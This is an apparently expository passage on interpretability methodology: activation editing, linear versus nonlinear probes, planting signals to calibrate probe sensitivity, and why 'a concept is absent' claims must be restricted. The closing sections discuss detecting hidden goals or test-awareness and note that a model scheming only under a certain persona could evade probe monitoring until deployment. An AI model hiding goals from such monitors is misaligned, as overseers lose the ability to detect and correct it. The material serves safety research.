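A team that wants to make a model more honest by editing an activation needs to show that the edit changes honesty in the intended direction, works on new prompts and leaves other abilities intact. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of evidence that are easy to confuse here. After removing a component's activation, an experimenter can often repair the damage by putting the original activation back in the same prompt. A harder test is to patch the activation into a prompt that asks for a different computation. The answer should then shift towards the source prompt's answer more than it does with matched control activations.

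This requirement is in one way weaker than the one for belief, because the model doesn't have to use the edited direction in normal operation. In the small copying network, the second unit is zero on every real input, but adding to it still changes the output. That effect would be misleading evidence about how the network works, but editing the unit could still be a good way to control the output. Such an edit may create activations that no input produces, so the team has to test for side effects.

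A team that only wants different behaviour can retrain the model or block its output without controlling the concept. It needs causal control of the concept when it claims that the behaviour changed *because* the concept did, for example when it argues that a model will also be honest about subjects that nobody tested.

### What a chance-level score permits

The two-bit layer (a, b) is a useful check on these requirements because we know everything about it. Every linear probe for whether the bits differ has an AUROC of 0.5. The table shows what we can conclude about each claim from that score.

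| Claim | What the score permits | What is true of the layer |
|---|---|---|
| We can build an alarm for differing bits | Only that a linear probe on this layer won't work | A probe that reads the product ab is always right |
| The network takes the bits to differ | Nothing | One network with this layer computes the answer and another ignores b |
| We can change the output through this concept | Nothing | We can in the first network but not in the second |
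| The concept is absent | Nothing | The layer determines the answer completely |

So the score doesn't establish any of the four claims, and it counts against only one kind of alarm.

The third row also shows why control can be harder when a concept is nonlinear. Suppose the first network outputs |a − b|/2, which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match, and we want to turn "differ" into "match" by adding a single fixed vector to the activation. The vector would have to lower a − b from 2 to 0 for the pair (+1, −1), but raise it from −2 to 0 for (−1, +1). No fixed vector can do both, and one that works for the first pair raises the output for the second from 1 to 2. Replacing b with a works for both pairs, but the change it makes depends on the activation.

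### Saying that a concept is absent

A safety team may want to claim that a model has no hidden goal, or no concept of being tested. According to Su and Zhang, a linear probe may find nothing because the activations lack the information, the probe is too weak, or there are too few examples.

Their own study shows how much the third can matter. They used a linear probe to look in an image network's features for a drone's radial velocity (how fast it approaches or recedes). Their 176 video sequences came from only 22 flight programs. The correlation between the probe's predictions and the true velocities was at most 0.08. In simulations, their test detected a signal 80% of the time only when the correlation reached about 0.6, so it could have missed even a fairly strong signal.

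They checked this limit by planting artificial signals. When they added a signal directly to the probe's inputs, the test detected it at least as often as the simulations predicted. When they added it to the network's 512 features before reducing them to two principal components, the test never detected it, even at a correlation of 0.79, because the reduction had discarded the signal. Without the planted signals, they might have taken 0.6 as the limit for any signal in the features.

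A team could plant nonlinear concepts in the same way. Kutluozen and colleagues validated their tests on simulated networks whose factors they had chosen. To imitate XOR in real activations, the team would pick two directions, add +s or −s at random along each, and label each example by whether the two signs differ. A linear probe should fail to predict the label. The team would then reduce s until its nonlinear reader fails too.

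Planting only linear concepts would make the search look too sensitive. Suppose the activations have random noise with a standard deviation of 1 along each direction. If the label simply determines the sign of s along one direction, the average scores of the two classes are 2s standard deviations apart. For the XOR version, even a reader that knows both directions and multiplies them gets a gap of only

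2s² / √(1 + 2s²)

standard deviations. With s at 0.5, the gaps are 1 and 0.41. With s at 0.1, they are 0.2 and 0.02. The number of examples needed to detect a gap grows roughly with the inverse of its square, so the weak XOR concept needs about 100 times as many examples as the equally weak linear one. A reader that also has to find the directions needs still more.

Planted concepts may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, argue that the way researchers train a behaviour into a model affects what interpretability methods appear to show. They recommend checking that the model keeps its general abilities and that its written reasoning and activations still look natural.

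Another approach is to use increasingly powerful readers and see whether performance improves, with shuffled labels as a baseline for memorising. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that the performance gap between real and shuffled labels stayed large even for their largest nonlinear readers. A powerful reader may compute the concept itself, which can make an absent concept seem present. This matters less when testing for absence, because it can't make a present concept seem absent.

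If a larger probe doesn't help, that is some evidence that there is little nonlinear information to find. In *GENEB* (2026), a comparison of genomic models, a probe with 256 hidden units scored on average only 0.011 higher than a linear one, on a scale where 1 is perfect. But an average over many tasks can hide a large gain on one of them. Performance can also stay flat as the probe becomes more complex and then jump. If a concept is the product abc of three independent random bits, each +1 or −1, then every linear or quadratic score has zero correlation with it, while a cubic one can match it exactly. Lampinen and colleagues' networks learned a parity feature that combined four bits, so trained networks can contain concepts of this kind.

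The team should also probe several layers, because a concept that is nonlinear in one may be linear in the next. If a concept always determines which of two particular words the model scores higher, a linear probe on the final activation can decode it, because the difference between the two scores is a weighted sum of that activation's entries. So if no linear probe can decode the concept from the final activation at the point where the model produces the word, the concept doesn't determine that choice by itself. It could still determine whether the model answers "yes" or "no" in combination with something else, such as how the user phrased the question.

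None of these methods can exclude every possible reader, because information could be present in something like an encrypted form that no practical search would find. A team therefore cannot meet the requirement for absence if its claim is unrestricted. It can still make and test a limited claim: on these inputs, with this many examples, no reader in a stated family detected the concept in any layer, although the same readers detected planted concepts above a stated strength.

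The restriction to "these inputs" matters too. Hollinsworth and colleagues warn that if a model schemes only when a particular malicious persona is active, probing it at other times may not detect any risk. The concept could be absent from every activation the monitoring team tested and still appear after deployment.
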